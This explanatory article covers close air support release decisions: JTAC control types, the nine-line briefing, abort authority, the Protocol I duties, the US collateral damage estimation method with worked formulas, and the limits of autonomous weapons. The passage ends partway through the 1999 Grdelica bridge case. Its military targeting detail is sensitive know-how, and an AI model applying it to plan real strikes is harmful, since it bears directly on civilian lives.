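# Can machines match human judgment in releasing weapons for close air support when civilians are at risk?

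## Who consents to a weapon's release in close air support

Close air support (CAS) is air attack on hostile targets so near friendly troops that the aircrew and the ground force must coordinate every attack in detail. Jets, helicopters, gunships and remotely piloted aircraft all provide it. The person directing them from the ground is usually a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a specially qualified service member who normally moves with the troops who need help. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) sets out that service's minimum standards for the qualification. The controller and the crew must both agree before the aircraft releases a weapon, and either can call off the attack.

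The decision is hard because a second look may save a family sheltering in the target building, but troops under fire may be killed in the minute it takes. Neither the controller nor the aircrew can see inside the building. The controller may be lying behind a wall, able to see little but muzzle flashes, while the crew, several kilometres up, sees roofs and small moving figures through a camera.

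American doctrine contains the same conflict. Commanders can declare a no-fire area, into which nobody may fire, to protect a population or a religious site, for instance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) allows two exceptions. The headquarters that set up the area may lift the ban for a particular mission, and a commander whose troops come under attack from inside the area may fire back with the minimum force needed to defend them. So even with the strictest protection on the map, somebody on the spot has to judge whether the danger to troops is great enough to justify firing.

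### One attack, from request to assessment

US crews and controllers share a procedure, Joint Publication 3-09.3, whose 2014 edition has since been replaced. *Less Is More* (Brady, 2021) gives 2019 as the year of the edition then in force, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, lists the publication among those that can be opened only with a military access card. Some information about how the doctrine has changed is public. In 2014 the Joint Chiefs revised the discussion of control types and added material on attacks coordinated by data link and on aborting after launch. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes*, later Air Force doctrine covers data links and new kinds of controller team in more detail and leaves the details of execution to the joint publication. These Air Force changes concern equipment, organisation and duplicated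 text, and the basic order of an attack given here is long established.

In a hypothetical case, a patrol comes under machine-gun fire from a two-storey house at the edge of a village, and its commander wants air support. No air strike was planned in advance, so the controller sends an immediate request by radio. Headquarters further up the chain listen in, and under the usual procedure their silence counts as approval. The commander of the supported force also decides which targets come first, what effect the aircraft should have on them and when, and the pilot has no say in any of this.

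When the aircraft arrive, the crews check in with their position, weapons, sensors and remaining time. The controller updates them on the enemy, the friendly troops and any threat to the aircraft, then gives a "game plan", a short statement of how the attack will run. Brady (2020), an A-10 pilot, reproduces a radio call based on a real strike in the campaign against Islamic State. The controller announces Type 2 control (explained below) and an attack from the north on a column of vehicles, with single satellite-guided bombs at thirty-second intervals. The nearest friendly troops are 40 kilometres away. Brady objects that the US military runs such strikes as close air support even though there is no risk of hitting its own side. In such strikes, the "controller" may also be hundreds of kilometres from the target, working over a satellite radio, with no more direct a view than the crew has.

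A game plan also includes a method of attack, and the choice of method affects what the crew can judge. In a "bomb on target" attack, the crew must find the target by eye or with a sensor and aim at it. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the controller passes coordinates to the crew, who enter them into the weapon, and the weapon flies to that point. The Joint Chiefs forbid the crew to adjust those coordinates for any reason. A pilot who consents to such a release may never have seen the target and is relying on the coordinates and the people who produced them.

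Next comes the standard target briefing, which everyone calls the "nine-line" because it has nine lines in a fixed order:

1. the point from which the attack run starts
2. the heading from there to the target
3. the distance
4. the target's elevation
5. a description of the target
6. its location
7. the mark that will show it, or the laser that will guide the weapon
8. the position of friendly troops
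9. the direction in which the aircraft should leave

Remarks and restrictions follow. In the invented case, the controller might restrict the crew to an east-west run, so that a bomb falling long or short lands in a field rather than on the patrol or the neighbouring houses. The crew then reads back at least the elevation, the location and the restrictions. The controller listens for mistakes, because a misheard digit can put a bomb on a different building.

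A correct readback shows only that the controller and the crew have the same numbers. They must still confirm that they mean the same house, a step called correlation. The controller typically starts from a large, obvious feature, such as a bend in the river, and directs the crew from there to the road, along it to a blue gate, and then to the second house on the left. The crew reports what it sees in set words. "Contact" means it sees the reference point, "tally" the target itself, and "visual" the friendly troops. If the crew is sending video to the ground, the controller can check the picture directly.

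The aircraft turns in toward the target and the crew reports it. If all is in order, the controller says "cleared hot", which is the clearance, or permission to attack. The crew then makes its own last checks, and somebody in the aircraft presses the release. Release consent is the final permission, which the crew gives after clearance.

After release, a bomb falling from height h would take √(2h/g) seconds to reach the ground without air resistance, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From 6,000 metres, that is about 35 seconds, long enough for someone to walk 50 metres. The Joint Chiefs warn that it may be impossible to redirect a bomb flying to preset coordinates once it has left the aircraft, though some weapons with a laser seeker can still take new guidance on the way down. After impact, the crew and the controller assess the result and decide whether to attack again, and the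 controller passes on an estimate of the damage.

### What the controller must see

The controller's duty to look varies with the type of control.

| Type of control | What the controller must see | What one clearance covers | Words of clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Both the attacking aircraft and the target, with their own eyes | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
| Type 2 | Not necessarily either, but needs current target information from their own view, an observer or a video feed | One attack | "Cleared hot" |
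| Type 3 | Not necessarily either | Several attacks in one engagement, within stated limits | "Cleared to engage" |

Type 1 is the oldest form of control. The controller watches where the aircraft's nose is pointing and stops the attack if it doesn't line up with the target. *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a U.S. Marine Corps teaching text for new officers, reserves Type 1 for cases where the risk assessment requires the controller to see both the aircraft and the target, for example because watching the attack geometry is the best way to avoid hitting friendly troops. Type 1 is of little use at night or when the aircraft is barely visible at 6,000 metres, and Type 2 covers those conditions. No type is tied to a particular weapon. The Marine Corps intends the lowest-level commander receiving the support to choose the type, within the limits set by the risk assessment.

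In Type 3 control, the controller sets limits (these vehicles, that tree line, the next fifteen minutes) and the crew decides on each release within them without further approval. The controller keeps listening and can stop the engagement. This is the existing human arrangement closest to delegation to a machine, because one party sets the limits in advance and another applies them to situations as they arise.

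Commanders can go further and open a "kill box", a block of ground and airspace in which aircraft may attack surface targets without a terminal controller. The Joint Chiefs say that a kill box doesn't by itself confer authority to engage. Crews must still achieve positive identification (PID), meaning reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target, and meet the requirements for collateral damage estimation (CDE), the US military's stepwise method for estimating the risk to civilians. Without a controller, the judgments about the target and civilians fall to whoever remains in the process.

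### Clearance, consent and abort

A clearance permits the crew to release a weapon but does not require it to. A pilot who has heard "cleared hot" and then sees a bus pull up at the target house is expected to hold fire. In ordinary close air support, even a crew that is sure of its target needs a clearance before it may release. There are exceptions when troops in trouble have no qualified controller, and the crew then works with whoever is on the radio and takes on more of the responsibility itself.

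Guided weapons can split the crew's part further. A helicopter may fire a laser-guided Hellfire missile at a target which a second aircraft or a soldier on the ground is marking with a laser. The Joint Chiefs point out that the crew may then not see the target at all, so that identifying it correctly falls to the person holding the laser. (In this literature an "autonomous" designation is one where the firing aircraft marks its own target. Human beings do all of it, and the word has nothing to do with autonomous weapons.)

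An abort stops an attack before release or, with some guided weapons, diverts the weapon afterwards. The authority to abort is much wider than the authority to approve. Both the controller and the crew can abort, and a ground commander or an observer who notices something wrong can have the controller call it. One person's doubt is therefore enough to prevent a release, which needs several people to agree. Typical grounds are an aircraft lined up on the wrong building, friendly troops too close, or civilians coming into view. The call is usually the word "abort" spoken three times, and the crew is meant to break off first and ask afterwards.

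### The legal duties

These procedures operate under the law of war, whose fullest rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 sets out the duty of distinction as it applies to people: attackers may direct their fire at combatants and at civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, but at no other civilians. It also sets out the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful under this rule. Someone has to forecast both the deaths and the military advantage, then weigh one against the other.

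Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics with the aim of avoiding civilian harm or at least reducing it. They must also warn civilians in advance if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practicable in the situation at the time, so a patrol that is taking casualties is required to check less than a staff with two days to plan.

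Article 57 also requires attackers, even in the seconds before release, to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In its commentary on the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross reads this duty as falling mainly on the people carrying out the attack, since they are the ones who will notice. When Britain ratified the treaty, it recorded its understanding that the duty binds only those with the authority and the practical possibility of stopping the attack. Under either reading, the duty binds both the pilot and the controller. A machine in the pilot's place would need to be able to detect that the basis for the attack no longer held, or a person would have to be watching with enough time left to act.

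The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts the core duties as part of the customary law of war. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* sets out these duties for American forces, who may not make civilians the object of attack, must refrain from attacks in which the expected incidental harm would be excessive compared with the expected advantage, and must take feasible precautions. Since a 2023 revision, they must also presume that a person is a civilian unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. The manual is looser than Article 57 on cancellation, treating calling off an attack on new information as one of the feasible precautions. In a case like the bus outside the house, there would be little practical difference between the two texts.

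### Two ways of being wrong

Comparing people with machines requires a name for each kind of mistake. A wrongful release is one that the people involved would have had to abort if they had known the facts. A wrongful abort is calling off an attack that would have been justified if they had known the facts. If the house held a family and no gunmen, bombing it was a wrongful release. If it held only the gun crew and the pilot turned away because of a shape that looked like a child, that was a wrongful abort, and members of the patrol may have been hurt or killed as a result.

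Both definitions depend on the actual facts, whereas the law mostly judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A crew can therefore commit a wrongful release without breaking any rule. A careless crew can also break the duty of precaution but, by luck, hit only the enemy. A mistake is harder to establish when it concerns proportionality, because two people may know every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether the harm was excessive.

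A crew can release wrongly or abort wrongly, and reducing the risk of one error raises the risk of the other. Let p be the probability, given what the crew knows, that the facts require an abort, and let R and A be the harm from a wrongful release and a wrongful abort. Releasing has the lower expected harm only if p × R is smaller than (1 − p) × A, or equivalently, if p is smaller than A / (A + R). If a wrongful release counts as nine times as bad as a wrongful abort, the crew should hold fire whenever p exceeds one in ten. If troops are about to be overrun, A is larger and the threshold rises. This arithmetic doesn't replace the law, which forbids some attacks however badly the troops need them. But a designer who builds a machine for this job has to choose a ratio of R to A, openly or by default, while a pilot never has to write one down.

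Letting both the controller and the crew veto an attack prevents some wrongful releases but also causes some wrongful aborts. Suppose that each fails to notice one bad attack in ten and wrongly stops one good attack in ten. If their mistakes were independent, together they would let through one bad attack in a hundred and stop 19 good attacks in a hundred. But their mistakes are often not independent. The crew may be working from the controller's coordinates and the controller from the crew's video, so one false belief at the start can pass both checks. Adding a machine as a third check would prevent more wrongful releases to the extent that it errs in different cases from the people, but its false alarms would also cause more wrongful aborts.

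The two errors also leave very different records. A wrongful release may leave bodies and witnesses, and sometimes leads to an investigation. After a wrongful abort, usually nobody finds out what was in the house. Any count of past mistakes will therefore tend to understate the harm caution did.

### Remote pilots, advisory software and autonomous weapons

Public discussion often runs together three arrangements that differ in who gives release consent.

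A crew operates a remotely piloted aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper from a ground station, often on another continent. They hear the same nine-line and press the release. Distance changes what they can see and adds a delay to the link, but a person still consents to the weapon's release.

Advisory software also leaves consent to a person. A program may mark vehicles in a video feed, estimate a blast area or rank possible targets, but a person decides what to do with the results. The value of that decision depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree with the software.

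An autonomous weapon removes that person. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator once someone has switched it on. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these categories to the looser academic terms, with "human in the loop" roughly the semi-autonomous case and "human on the loop" closest to the supervised one.

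Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop. The 2023 directive, as the Department of Defense summarizes it, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officially, the department uses less autonomy than this policy allows. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News, in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. However, the targeting doctrine the department revised that April anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

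In the invented case, whether the weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what the controller clears. Suppose that the aircraft has no crew and software flies it. If the controller designates the machine gun in the upper window, and the software steers the aircraft and drops the bomb on that gun, the weapon is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target, even though no person released the bomb. If the controller instead clears the aircraft to attack any armed men it finds along the street in the next fifteen minutes, the weapon is autonomous because the software selects the targets. The second clearance closely resembles Type 3 control, except that software, rather than a crew, must tell a rifle from a shovel and notice the bus.

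## How collateral damage is estimated before a strike

Collateral damage estimation (CDE), the American method for estimating a strike's risk to civilians, consists of fixed steps, tables of distances and some arithmetic. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015) sets out the procedure. The tables are in separate documents and draw on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models.

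Commanders must apply the method when they judge whether an attack would be proportionate. The estimate is only one input to that judgment, and danger to friendly troops or the importance of the mission may outweigh it. The Joint Chiefs call the result a conservative picture of the risk, but warn commanders against treating it as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data".

In its simplest form, the method comes down to five questions:

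1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or special hazards, such as a chemical plant, within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require a higher commander to decide?

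The calculation helps establish what lies within range, which weapon would do less harm and how many people an attack might hurt. It can't show that the target is the right one, and misidentified targets account for most collateral damage incidents, according to operational feedback that the Joint Chiefs cite. The analyst only confirms that somebody else has positively identified the target, and stops work if nobody has. The commander judges whether the harm would be excessive.

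### The radius and the hazard area

Most of the method depends on the collateral effects radius (CER), the distance from a detonation within which the risk to civilians exceeds a set threshold. The radius combines the reach of the warhead's effects with an allowance for the weapon missing its aimpoint. Analysts draw it around the aimpoint, or around the outline of a larger target such as a barracks, and the ground inside is the collateral hazard area. The result is "low" if this area contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects. Otherwise, it is "high" and the analysis continues.

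The allowance for a miss has two parts. Delivery error measures how far weapons scatter around the point at which the crew aimed them. Its standard measure, CE90, is the radius of a circle around the aimpoint in which 90% of the weapons should land. Target location error measures how far the coordinates may be from the real target. The true position should lie within a distance TLE90 of the coordinates 90% of the time. The Joint Chiefs combine the two as a root sum square:

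TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

This total is smaller than the plain sum of the two errors. If the errors are independent, they are seldom both large and in the same direction, and they sometimes partly cancel each other.

Suppose an armed truck is parked on a track 60 metres from a house (all numbers here are invented). The delivery error is 6 metres and the target location error is 8 metres, so the total error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. If the warhead's effects reach 40 metres, adding the total error gives a radius of 50 metres. This addition is a simplification, since the official tables give combined values and users don't calculate them. The house lies outside the radius, so the result is "low".

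Because the formula squares the errors, the larger one has a disproportionate effect on the total. Halving the delivery error in this example, from 6 metres to 3, would cut the total from 10 metres to about 8.5. Halving the location error, from 8 metres to 4, would cut it to about 7.2. Better coordinates would therefore help more here than a more accurate bomb.

An attack rated "low" can still harm people outside the hazard area. In the first three levels of analysis, the probability that fragments, or whatever else is the warhead's main hazard, will seriously wound a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground must be below 10%. The Joint Chiefs specify that the person is wearing a summer-weight uniform. A serious wound is one that incapacitates the person and needs treatment at a medical facility. If 100 people were standing just outside the hazard area and each had a 2% chance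 of such a wound, an attack rated low would seriously wound two of them on average.

The tables also assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs warn that the true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground. However, they round the table values up and, for guided bombs, base them on the least accurate guidance system for the warhead. These choices make the estimate more cautious for a typical weapon in typical conditions, but they can't guarantee a cautious estimate everywhere.

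### Five levels of analysis

Analysts begin with the crudest and most cautious test and refine it only as far as necessary. If the estimated collateral damage is low, the analysis ends and the attack may go ahead under the conditions for that level. If it is high, analysts move to the next level, where they consider a narrower range of weapons.

| Level | What analysts consider | Threshold | Conditions after a "low" result |
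|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Less than 10% probability of a serious wound | None, apart from a few listed exceptions |
| 2. General | Any precision-guided weapon, with separate radii for single warheads and cluster weapons | As at Level 1 | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering | A particular warhead and fuse | As at Level 1 | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, sometimes with a delayed fuse |
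| 4. Refined | A particular warhead and the construction of nearby buildings | Less than 1% fractional structural damage from blast | That warhead, normally detonating underground or inside the target |
| 5. Casualty | The number of civilians whom the attack may hurt | A casualty limit from the rules of engagement | The earlier conditions and, if necessary, a restriction on the time of attack |

Level 1 involves the most work, even though its radius is the coarsest. Analysts confirm the target's identity, outline it, and check that the rules of engagement allow an attack. They then find out whether the target also serves civilians, search the hazard area for protected objects, and look for anything that could release poison or cause a flood. They may ignore a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house without a roof. If their imagery is more than 90 days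 old, they must tell the commander about the added risk.

The collateral damage estimate for the armed truck would almost certainly be high at Levels 1 and 2, because the radii used at those levels cover much larger bombs. The estimate is low at Level 3 only because the planners have chosen a particular small warhead, so the crew is not allowed to switch to a heavier bomb and keep the same estimate.

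The threshold changes at Level 4 because the Joint Chiefs assume that civilians are indoors. They consider injury from a collapsing building the main danger there, so analysts assess how well each kind of structure resists blast. The Joint Chiefs define the threshold inconsistently, as less than 1% fractional structural damage in one place and less than 1% probability of such damage in another. They also concede that they have not characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although troops have seen it cause significant danger to civilians.

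The assumption about people indoors doesn't hold for a market. If an outdoor gathering place lies within the Level 3 hazard area, the target must go to Level 5, however well the neighbouring buildings would withstand the bomb.

Planners have five approved ways to reduce the harm, and each has drawbacks. A delayed fuse lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes, so the ground or the target building absorbs the fragments, but the crater throws out debris. An air burst does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to anyone in the open. Since most fragments fly forward, the crew can attack along a line that points away from a school. Planners can also rely on a wall or another building to shield civilians, or move the aimpoint further from them. A delayed fuse or a shifted aimpoint may leave the target undamaged, and a fixed heading may take the aircraft over enemy guns. The Joint Chiefs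 acknowledge that the restrictions added at higher levels of analysis increase the risk to the mission and to friendly forces.

### Counting possible casualties

At Level 5, analysts estimate a number of people. For each building in the hazard area, they use this formula:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table of typical occupancy for houses, schools, places of worship and so on, by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors near an ordinary military target, it is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half. It is 1 for everyone in an affected outdoor area.

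In an example that again uses invented numbers, each floor of a two-storey house measures 25 by 40 feet. The house has 2,000 square feet of floor, half of it inside the outer part of the hazard area. The regional table gives three people per 1,000 square feet by day and eight by night. The night estimate is 1 × 8 × 0.25, or two casualties. The day estimate is 0.75, which analysts round up to one. If the rules of engagement set a limit of one casualty, the result is low with the restriction "day attack only".

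If one corner of the house reached into the inner half of the radius, the factor would be 1, the estimates would rise to at least eight by night and three by day, and the target would be rated high at any hour. Moving the aimpoint a metre or two can therefore quadruple the estimate, though nothing about the bomb or the house changes so abruptly. Using only two fixed values makes the calculation quick and repeatable but somewhat less realistic.

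The occupancy figure is probably the weaker part of the estimate during a battle. It comes from a table that describes normal life, but fighting may empty one street and crowd three families into a single cellar on the next. Analysts may replace the table with a count from the commander on the ground, but the Joint Chiefs accept that refined estimate only while observers keep watching the target and local patterns of life. They also say that nobody should present the result as a precise "casualty count".

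### What the estimate leaves out

The armed truck was parked when the analyst measured 60 metres to the house. Suppose it starts driving toward the house at 15 metres per second, on a road that passes the front door, just as the crew releases a bomb that takes 10 seconds to arrive. The truck comes within 50 metres of the house in less than a second, stays within that distance for almost seven seconds, and is 90 metres beyond the house when the bomb explodes. If the driver stops at the door instead, the bomb explodes at the house.

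For a moving target, the estimate depends on the distance to civilian objects at detonation, which nobody can know for certain at release. The Joint Chiefs permit a low result only if analysts can be reasonably confident that the target will be far enough away. The analysts must allow for the weapon's time of flight, any delay between clearance and launch, and the target's speed and manoeuvres. They can also draw the 50-metre radius around each house along the route and treat the road inside those circles as giving a high result. A single roadside house would rule out 100 metres of road. This method assumes that the weapon keeps updating its aim as the target moves, and that it hits a moving target about as accurately as a fixed one.

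If the truck stays parked and a pedestrian walks towards it from 60 metres away at 1.5 metres per second, he will be 45 metres from it when the bomb lands. That is well inside the hazard area, but the estimate is still "low" because the method excludes transient civilians, people passing through whose presence nobody could predict with reasonable certainty. The Joint Chiefs give people walking down a street and cars on a road as examples. Analysts must still account for crowds they can predict, such as rush-hour traffic, a football match or a parade.

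The estimate deliberately excludes people who may or may not turn up, because nobody can count them reliably and allowing for a possible passer-by on every street would make the estimate high for almost every urban target. This leaves the crew or the controller to spot any pedestrian just before the bomb lands. Once they see one, the estimate is out of date, and a machine that relied only on it would not stop the strike.

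The method doesn't account for malfunctions either, because the Joint Chiefs assume that the weapon and its guidance will work as designed. The 10 metres of error in the example cover ordinary scatter but not a guidance failure. The tables also don't cover changes that the operator makes to the delivery. If a pilot under fire releases in a way that raises the delivery error from 6 metres to 20, the total error rises to about 21.5 metres and the radius to 61.5. The house is then inside the hazard area, although the analyst's estimate still places it outside.

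The method also excludes secondary explosions, because analysts can't consistently measure or predict what a hidden store of ammunition or fuel will do. Defense Daily describes a strike in western Mosul on 17 March 2017, in which an American aircraft dropped a 558-pound guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb had a delayed fuse, which is one of the method's precautions. It killed the snipers but also, according to the Defense Department's report that year, set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died.

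The officer who approved the strike didn't know that the building was full of people. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, had received conflicting information about whether the risk to civilians was high. Defense Daily reports that the investigating officer concluded the approving officer would have refused permission if he had known about the crowd. Preventing these deaths required finding out who was inside or suspecting the explosives, not calculating the bomb's own effects more accurately.

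### How much of the method applies in close air support

The full procedure often doesn't apply in close air support, because the method requires no estimate for direct-fire weapons of up to 105 mm. The exemption covers weapons used to support ground troops, including the 30 mm cannon of the A-10 attack jet, 2.75-inch rockets and the 105 mm gun of the AC-130 gunship. The Joint Chiefs reason that the danger to civilians comes from how the rounds spread over the target area, not from the explosive effect of each warhead. That seems more convincing for a 20 mm cannon than for a 105 mm high-explosive shell. Aircrews must still observe distinction and proportionality when they use these weapons.

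The method also doesn't limit self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy. They should use no more force, in nature, duration and scope, than a decisive response requires. No one may cite the method as the only reason for delaying fire on a lawful military target. A patrol under machine-gun fire can therefore ask for a bomb without waiting for someone to work through the method's five levels. The law of war still applies, but the crew and the controller may have to apply it without a formal estimate.

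If there is time for some analysis, the controller, an artillery observer or the aircrew can make a short estimate, known as field collateral damage estimation (CDE). They usually pass it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this "a degraded mode of CDE" that can increase the risk. They want it to use the same concepts and tables as a formal estimate, and they want a certified analyst somewhere in the chain that approves the fire. Someone should also record the call for later review. Certified analysts make the formal estimates, typically in an operations centre, with imagery and specialist help if time permits.

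Field estimation typically stops before Level 4, where estimators judge how nearby buildings would withstand the blast. This is a serious restriction in villages, where there will often be a house inside the Level 3 radius. The controller may then have to ask for a smaller weapon, turn to the operations centre, use a gun that needs no estimate, or rely on self-defence if the troops are in danger. The last two options involve the least calculation and are most likely to be used when the situation is most urgent.

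A program that works through all five levels of the estimate in a second should do better than a tired controller reading distances off a map, at least on the arithmetic. Software has done these calculations for years. But a controller also looks at the street, talks to the patrol and may know that the shop on the corner opens at eight. A test that gave both sides the same finished list of buildings and occupants would be unfair because it would leave out most of what the controller contributes.

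### Revisions and the casualty cutoff value

The method has changed several times. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's first instruction in the series, merged a 2007 estimation manual with a separate policy on sites that forces may not strike. It also renamed the radius, which had been called the "effective miss distance". Revisions followed in 2012 and 2015. The 2015 edition removed a check on minimum target size from Level 2. It also changed most of the attack headings that analysts derive to protect civilians from restrictions to recommendations.

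The best-known change was to the Level 5 casualty limit, formally called the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. In the 2015 version, if the estimate exceeded this limit at every available time of attack, the target normally went to the Secretary of Defense or the President for approval. The cutoff therefore determined who could approve a strike, but not whether the strike was lawful. An attack below the cutoff could still be unlawful if the target had little military value.

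Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the military came to set limits on the number of civilians a strike could put at risk. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American campaign in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer refused to allow a strike because nobody could prove that the four people near him were bodyguards, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. A commander with a limit of six would then know that he could strike a target with four possible civilians nearby.

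The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. It also varied with the target. Gersten put it at 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. He recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request authority for 15, and said Austin never refused such requests and always told him to do what he thought best.

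The Pentagon stopped using the cutoff in 2018 and removed it from the next version of the instruction, 3160.01C. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not been "effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch disagreed, saying that a number forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm they will accept. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians, but the article gives no figures. A quieter phase of a war could also lead to both a low cutoff and few deaths, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that the cutoff protected civilians.

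David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, took the opposite view, arguing that a cutoff of zero went far beyond the law and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His argument is stronger against a fixed rule of zero than against a higher cutoff above which the decision simply goes to a more senior officer. But referring the decision also takes time, which troops under fire may not have.

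The rest of the method remains in use. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites revision 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024, and still covers the five levels, the radius tables and the casualty worksheet. Details such as the thresholds may have changed since 2015. The course lasts five days, and students must score at least 80% in both a practical and a written exam. The school introduces automated estimation in a one-hour lesson after the exams and doesn't test students on it. Schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands also use the course, as does a NATO centre in Britain.

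### Comparing estimates with actual casualties

A method that predicts casualties can be checked by comparing its predictions with the number of people the strikes actually killed or injured. It is disputed whether the Pentagon does this. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that the department regularly updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. He also said it was generally impractical to produce statistics on how well one estimation tool reduces civilian casualties, because many other factors affect the outcome, including the enemy's actions.

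Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He considered such statistics practical and necessary because he and his colleagues had observed differences between predicted and actual collateral damage. The article doesn't report how large these differences were or whether the predictions tended to be too high or too low.

Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile the two sets of numbers. Investigators had visited strike sites in Afghanistan, but he said those visits stopped in 2015. He also recalled using old census figures to plan strikes in Iraq in 2003, which built an error into the estimates. He pointed out that if the predictions are too high, commanders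 may be holding back when they could lawfully use more force, and if the predictions are too low, strikes are harming more civilians than commanders expect.

The spokesman had a point that such a comparison is difficult. If analysts predict no casualties and three people die, the radius may have been wrong, but the crew may also have hit the wrong house, a family may have walked into the street, or the target may have been full of explosives. Each cause would need a different remedy. Investigators could distinguish many of these causes by recording the estimate, the point of impact and who was there for each strike, but they would need access to the site or to reliable witnesses. Until someone publishes such records, outsiders can check the method's arithmetic but not how often its predictions are correct.

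## The last-second abort and the pilot's intuition

The crew and the controller have to deal with any pedestrian the collateral damage estimate did not anticipate. Whether they can save him depends on how soon they notice him and what they can still do with the weapon. They rarely have complete evidence in the last seconds, so it also depends on how much they trust a feeling that something is wrong.

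### How much time an abort has

Before release, a crew can take another look, question the controller or fly low over the target to see how people react. Aborting at this stage only delays the strike, although the delay may be very dangerous for a patrol under fire. After release, the crew can learn only what its camera shows, and at some point before the weapon lands it can no longer stop the attack.

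| Stage | What the crew can still learn | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Whatever another look, a question or a low pass reveals | Keep the weapon on the aircraft |
| Weapon in flight, with time to steer | Whatever comes into view of a camera | Divert a weapon that accepts new guidance |
| Last few seconds | Whatever comes into view of a camera | Nothing that would move the explosion far enough |

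A bomb flying to preset coordinates generally can't be diverted after release. With a laser-guided bomb, the person holding the laser can slide the spot onto empty ground and the bomb follows, which aircrews call "shifting cold". Switching the laser off doesn't work, because the bomb keeps falling and lands somewhere near the original aimpoint. Moving the spot too abruptly can have the same result, because the seeker covers only a limited patch of ground. A careful crew therefore picks the empty ground before release, but in a crowded village there may be none within reach.

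A simple calculation gives an idea of when the middle stage ends. Let t be the number of seconds until impact, r the seconds somebody needs to notice the civilians, decide and move the laser, and a the bomb's sideways acceleration. The furthest the bomb can shift its point of impact is roughly:

d = ½ × a × (t − r)²

Suppose that the bomb can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, about the same as gravity, and that the operator takes two seconds to react. If the operator notices the danger ten seconds before impact, the bomb can move 320 metres sideways. At five seconds it can move 45 metres, and at three seconds only 5. Moving 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds of turning, so the operator must notice the danger at least 6.5 seconds before impact. These invented figures are generous, since a real bomb takes time to respond and loses speed as it turns. If the controller sees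 the civilians first and has to radio the crew, the reaction takes longer.

A machine could shorten the reaction time r, but not the time the bomb needs to turn. If software needed only 0.2 seconds to detect the civilians and move the laser, it could divert the bomb as late as 4.7 seconds before impact instead of 6.5. Those 1.8 seconds could save a life. However, a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 70 metres in 4.7 seconds, so it could still enter the hazard area when it is too late for a human or machine to divert the bomb.

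### A train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in eastern Serbia. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. At about 11.40 a.m., two bombs struck a five-carriage passenger train crossing the bridge, killing at least ten people and injuring at least 15. This was a planned strike on a fixed target, so there were no friendly troops nearby whom a delay would have endangered.

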